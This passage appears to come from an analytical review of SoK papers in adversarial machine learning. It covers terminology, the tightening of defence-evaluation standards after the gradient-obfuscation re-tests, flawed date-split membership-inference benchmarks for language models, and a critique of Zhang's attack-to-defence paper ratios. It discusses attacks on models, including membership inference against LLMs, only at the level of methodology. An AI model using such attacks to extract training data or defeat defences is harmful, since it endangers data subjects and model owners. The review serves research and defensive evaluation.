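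Some attacks also have different names in different papers. Working out the share of women in a training set is called property inference in the NIST taxonomy, while Duddu, He and colleagues call it distribution inference. Most authors use "model extraction" for copying a model, but Appel uses "model stealing". Duddu, He and colleagues include it in "unauthorized model ownership", which also covers obtaining an identical copy. The copy may be called a substitute, surrogate, auxiliary or shadow model.

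These synonyms do less damage than the shifting meanings of "white-box". A specialist soon learns that a surrogate and a substitute are usually the same thing, but a reader who sees "white-box" in two papers has no warning when the term describes different attackers. Synonyms do make it harder to search the literature, which is how SoK authors find the papers they organise.

Vassilev and colleagues still saw "notable differences in terminology in different stakeholder communities" in March 2025, seven years after the first SoK on the subject. They cited these differences as a reason for producing their taxonomy.

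The vocabulary has also been slow to reach the people who build systems. Appel describes an interview study by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of the machine learning practitioners rated security as important or very important. Yet 24% had not heard of any of the four common attacks mentioned to them: inversion, evasion, impersonation and poisoning. "Impersonation" isn't in NIST's index, and a few of the practitioners may have known an attack by another name, but "evasion" and "poisoning" are among the most settled terms in the field.

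## Whether evaluation standards changed

A shared vocabulary is of limited use if researchers test "membership inference" in ways that can't be compared. Several SoKs gave advice on testing, but other papers did too, often earlier. An SoK can reasonably be credited with changing a standard if it proposed a rule first, or if later researchers cite it for the rule and follow it.

### How defences came to face harder tests

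Standards changed most clearly for defences against adversarial examples, starting at machine learning conferences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR whose inventors claimed they withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and attacks within the limits set by the inventors defeated six of these completely and one partially. Without the adversarial training that some inventors had added, four of the seven left the model with no accuracy under attack.

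Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence hides the gradient instead of removing the model's errors. One sign is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change an image without limit. Papernot and colleagues had warned about hidden gradients in their SoK, which appeared as a preprint in 2016. But Athalye and colleagues credit the idea to *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, which was not an SoK.

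A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who invent or review defences. They advised inventors to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then to try hard to break their own defence with attacks designed for it, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences. They also advised inventors to publish their code and trained models. When Athalye's group re-tested the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating their security.

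The guide repeats all five warning signs from 2018 as checks. It also has a rule that an image counts as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks fool a defended model on opposite halves of the test images, the model is vulnerable on every image, but a table that lists 50% for each attack would not show this.

Carlini and colleagues drew on one SoK, a 2017 paper by Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot about security as a scientific pursuit, not about machine learning. They credit it partly for the general idea of an adaptive adversary. Their reference list has four works led by Papernot, who co-wrote the guide, but not Papernot's SoK.

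Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-tested more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They held that any claim that a technique improves robustness needs the support of a strong adaptive evaluation. They were judging the original tests, and did not conclude that the techniques were worthless. RobustBench, a public ranking that Francesco Croce and colleagues launched the same year, tests every defence with the same set of attacks under the same limits. This makes scores comparable, but a fixed set of attacks can't exploit the particular weaknesses of each new defence.

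Two papers that were not SoKs added further rules in 2022. At Oakland, another group led by Carlini argued that researchers should report a membership inference attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, instead of its average success. At USENIX Security, Daniel Arp and colleagues described ten common pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning, such as unrepresentative data and unrealistic threat models, and looked for them in 30 published papers. Sommer and Paxson's 2010 SoK had already made some of the same points about data and threat models.

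The two SoKs that deal most directly with how to test attacks came later, Suya's in 2024 and Meeus's in 2025. Suya and colleagues cite the 2019 guide for some of their advice, such as running attacks until they converge, which they say also applies to black-box attacks. They mainly added the rule that researchers should compare attacks by running time instead of number of steps.

### Learning the rules and following them

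The rules for defences soon spread beyond the people who wrote them. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) repeats the guide's main principles. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches the three ways of hiding a gradient that Athalye's group identified.

Following the guide's rules properly is harder. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) has an appendix that answers the guide's checklist item by item. Its answer on the threat model mostly lists things the defence does not contain, and doesn't state the attacker's goals, knowledge or capabilities. Its answer on adaptive attacks names one designed for the paper's model, but also a general-purpose attack from 2017. Carlini and colleagues had warned readers not to use the checklist mindlessly, because a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every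 item and some of the strongest defences did not.

Carlini and Tramèr were still criticizing poor testing six years after the guide. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that weak evaluations often hindered progress even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images. They consider the situation worse for language models because the problems are less clearly defined. It is easy to tell when a picture of a cat is mislabeled, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

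Tests of black-box attacks seem to have changed less than tests of white-box ones. *RobustBlack* (2024) says that, "in contrast to white-box research", researchers still developed black-box attacks using large changes to the image, small models and undefended targets. This is only one group's judgement, but the publication dates are consistent with it. The guide and RobustBench, which are mainly about white-box tests, had been available for several years, whereas Suya's SoK on black-box attacks did not appear until 2024.

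*RobustBlack* also supports the SoK's advice to use harder targets, since ordinary adversarial training was enough to stop most of the leading black-box attacks. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) reports the related flaw that a popular way of testing transfer attacks gives the attacker knowledge a black-box attacker wouldn't have. Neither paper is good evidence that the SoK changed anyone's practice, because two papers are a tiny sample and researchers could have noticed either problem in their own experiments. Neither problem concerns running time, the subject of the SoK's most distinctive rule.

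### Membership inference in 2025 and 2026

More evidence is available on the SoK by Meeus and colleagues, who asked researchers to split data randomly into members and non-members instead of taking the two from different periods. Eleven papers from May 2025 to October 2026 tested membership inference on language models or on models that also handle images or sound. Five used comparable members and non-members, five reported results on data split by date, and one is unclear. The 11 papers are not a random sample, so these counts can't be used to estimate the shares for the whole field.

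All five papers that use date-split data propose new ways to detect a language model's original training data. Each reports results on WikiMIA, one of the date-split datasets that Meeus's group had criticised. *Gap-K%* (2026), *PDR* (2026) and *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) appeared in January, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) appeared in March. In September, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reported beating the strongest competing method by 1.7% on WikiMIA and by 3.5% on a set of Stack Exchange posts also split by date, but gains this small mean very little on date-split data.

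At least three of the five also used MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan's group built from the random split of Pythia's data. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* reports an AUC of 0.96 on WikiMIA and lower scores on MIMIR, and attributes the drop to "similar data". But a fair test needs members and non-members to be similar. If an attack does much worse when they are, it had most likely been using the differences between them.

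The papers that used comparable groups of members and non-members mostly had another purpose or an easier way to get a random split. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained their own models, with up to a billion parameters, so they could decide which texts went in. Three of them also co-wrote the SoK, so this is not independent uptake. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning, which takes less compute than full training, and includes a word-count classifier, which did no better than chance. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent benchmarks it checked, so it used random splits for its own tests.

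The other two papers in this group introduce new benchmarks. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of training to split texts randomly into members and non-members. Developers shuffle the training data, and a few publish both the order and copies of the model saved during training. The benchmark uses a copy of Pythia saved late in its first pass through the data. Members are texts the model had already been trained on, and non-members are texts that came later in that pass. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups should differ only in whether the model had been trained on them.

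Four kinds of classifier that used only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split. Six published attacks, each tried on five sizes of Pythia, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. The method works only for models whose developers publish the training data, its order and saved copies of the model, which rules out most commercial models.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took a different approach with OLMo 2, another model with public training data. They discarded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-word sequences with the training data, then chose members that matched the remaining non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A word-count classifier averaged 0.50 on the matched texts, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other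 texts. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed an attack's AUC by as much as 0.42. Four of the eight earlier benchmarks the paper lists are split by date, including one from 2025.

The remaining paper, *G-Drift MIA* (2026), cites Meeus's SoK and uses equal numbers of members and non-members. This prevents an attack from scoring well by always giving the more common answer, but it doesn't make the two groups alike.

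The SoK gets only part of the credit, even from researchers who fixed the problem. *CheckMIABench* cites Meeus's group for one finding, that word counts could separate some filtered versions of the Pythia split, but relies mainly on the research paper by Das and colleagues for the general criticism. *OLMo-Detect* also follows Das's paper for its word-count check. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions, credits Duan's and Das's groups. Das's and Meeus's groups posted their papers in the same week, so researchers would probably have heard about the problem without the SoK.

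Carlini's 2022 rule, to report a true positive rate at a low false positive rate, spread much further. At least seven of the 11 papers follow it, including all five that used date-split data. The likely reason is that a researcher can compute another measure from the same results in seconds, whereas a random split may require a new dataset or a new model.

Papers now also apply the rule less strictly. Four of the five papers with date-split data use a false positive rate of 5%, which is 50 times the 0.1% that Carlini's group suggested. Small test sets may be one reason. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* uses 120 non-members from its new WikiMIA-25 dataset, which is too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

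A better measure doesn't fix bad data either. Das's word-count classifier found 94.7% of the members of WikiMIA at a 5% false positive rate without access to a model, compared with 84% for the attack in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) calls for a standard benchmark as well as better measures, but its evidence is thin. It compares only four studies, and it describes the data used by Hayes and colleagues as collected after training, although that group trained the models itself.

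### What conferences ask for

A conference that adopted an SoK's rules would probably include them in its instructions to authors. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy links to the public list of SoKs in its 2027 call for papers, but doesn't name any of them as a standard for testing attacks or defences. The call has detailed rules on ethics, the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the use of generative AI. It also strongly encourages authors to share their code and data, as the 2019 guide did, but doesn't mention the guide.

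This is only one call for papers, and reviewers may know the SoKs well and apply their advice informally. But the call comes from the conference that invented the SoK format, and Papernot is one of its two programme chairs, so an SoK is more likely to appear as a standard here than in most other calls.

### Zhang's count of attacks and defences

Under most of the rules described so far, people who propose defences must do more than people who propose attacks. Zhang argued in a May 2026 position paper that this difference is one cause of a wider imbalance, in which researchers are better at demonstrating how AI systems fail than at protecting them. Zhang's main evidence is a count of the works cited by 16 SoKs from leading security venues.

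Each cited work got one label, based on its title and the SoK's description of it, or on its abstract if those were unclear. A paper counted as an attack paper if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness. It counted as a defence paper if it mainly aimed to prevent, detect, limit or rule out such exploitation. The count excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant side. Zhang counted each work once even if several SoKs cited it, which gave 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

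| Where the papers appeared | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

Zhang also looked at 21 ordinary surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, with an average of 2.15.

Some labels are debatable. Zhang counts tools that prevent facial recognition as attacks because they make a model fail, but the people who use them are protecting their privacy. The SoK on these tools supplies 48 attack papers and 13 defence papers. Swapping the two labels would lower the overall ratio to about 1.10, if no other SoK cites those papers. Zhang doesn't report how often two people would have chosen the same label.

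Zhang gives several reasons for the imbalance. An attack is publishable if it works once, against one version of one model. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the model slow or inaccurate, and a later paper may still break the defence. Defences can also cost more to build. For example, researchers can read a neural network's parameters from a chip's power use or radiation with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, but protecting the chip may require a new design. Companies may also keep good defences secret, so published work probably understates what exists.

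Athalye and colleagues had already pointed out the unequal burden of proof in 2018. But most attack papers also claim that the new attack is better than earlier ones, and a single success can't prove that. The most serious problems that Suya's and Meeus's groups found were in such claims. Zhang is therefore right that attack papers have often faced tests that were too easy. Testing attacks more strictly would address this directly, but would not by itself produce more defences.

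The first of two replies Zhang considers is that researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should have more attack papers. Zhang answers that the gap opened around 2016 and widened as the field grew, and was largest in 2021. The second reply is that existing defences are hard to put into practice, and that engineering would help more than further papers. Zhang partly accepts this, but points out that defences known only inside companies don't add to public knowledge. Zhang leaves open how to change the incentives.

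### How much depends on one SoK

Suya's SoK on black-box attacks supplies 172 attack papers and only 5 defence papers. Li's SoK on certified robustness supplies 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Each supplies more papers than any of the other 14 SoKs, so the total may depend heavily on whether these two are included.

Some papers are cited by more than one SoK, so removing an SoK does not necessarily remove every paper it cites from the merged totals. The figures for the individual SoKs add up to 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, including 143 repeated attack entries and 45 repeated defence entries that the merged totals leave out. If no other SoK cited any of the 172 attack papers in Suya, removing Suya would leave 472 attack papers. Any that another SoK also cited would stay in the count. The table gives the lowest and highest figures that the totals allow.

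| SoKs included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Without Suya's | 472–615 | 513–518 | 0.91–1.20 |
| Without Li's | 625–644 | 356–401 | 1.56–1.81 |
| Without either | 453–596 | 351–396 | 1.14–1.70 |

Without Suya's SoK, defence papers are certain to outnumber attack papers if fewer than 41 of its 172 attack papers also appear in the other 15 SoKs. The overlap is probably that small. Some of the 172 are famous, but most are specialised methods for fooling image classifiers, which an SoK on speech, privacy or hardware has little reason to cite. Zhang has published the labelled lists, from which the exact overlap can be counted.

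The lead for attack papers is therefore fragile, but it doesn't depend on Suya's SoK alone. Attack papers are still ahead when both extreme SoKs are excluded, whatever the overlap. They are also ahead in 12 of the 16 SoKs in Zhang's table (the text gives 11). The median SoK cites 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper.

The choice of subjects better explains much of the imbalance. Nine of the 16 SoKs are about a kind of attack or, in the case of facial recognition, tools that Zhang labels as attacks. Three are about a kind of defence. The other four, including Papernot's SoK and the 2024 one by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, together cite 196 attack papers and 176 defence papers before merging, a ratio of 1.11. Zhang acknowledges that the most one-sided SoKs are about particular attacks or defences, and that citations in SoKs do not directly measure what researchers produce.

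The trend over time may have the same weakness. Suya's SoK could account for much of the widening gap that Zhang uses to answer the first reply, because most of the attacks it covers date from 2018 to 2022.

### Which venue findings survive

The finding about security venues holds up best. Suya's reference list has roughly 15 attack papers from such venues. Removing all of them from Zhang's count, while keeping every defence paper, would still leave 174 attack papers and 90 defence papers, or 1.9 to 1. Removing Li's SoK as well would probably raise the ratio, because it would remove far more defence papers than attack papers.

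Attack papers outnumber defence papers at AI venues by only 35, and that lead almost certainly depends on Suya's SoK, which cites about 120 attack papers from machine learning and computer vision conferences. Without Suya's SoK, the lead would disappear even if other SoKs cited two thirds of those 120. If they cited none, defence papers would lead by 297 to about 212.

The most extreme ratios, for computer vision conferences, are doubtful for the same reason. Zhang reports 17 attack papers for each defence paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Suya's group had searched that conference for black-box attacks, and its reference list includes 14 of them, so the ratio may mostly reflect that search.

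NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI each have more defence papers than attack papers in Zhang's count. This might be evidence that machine learning reviewers are more receptive to defences, as Zhang suggests. But nearly a third of all the defence papers come from Li's SoK on certified robustness, and much of the work on that subject appeared at machine learning conferences. Without that SoK, attack papers could outnumber defence papers at some of these conferences.

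Even the ratio for security venues doesn't show that their reviewers prefer attacks. It could also mean that researchers submit more attack papers there, or that the SoKs happen to cover attacks that security researchers study. Separating these explanations would require the number of attack and defence papers each conference rejected.

Counting papers also ignores how much each one contributes. By Zhang's definition, Athalye and colleagues' paper would count as one attack paper, although it re-tested nine defences and listed mistakes for later designers to avoid. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten arXiv papers proposing defences, only one set out to re-test earlier defences. A conference that wanted more reliable defences might therefore benefit from accepting more papers that re-test them, which Zhang counts as attack papers.
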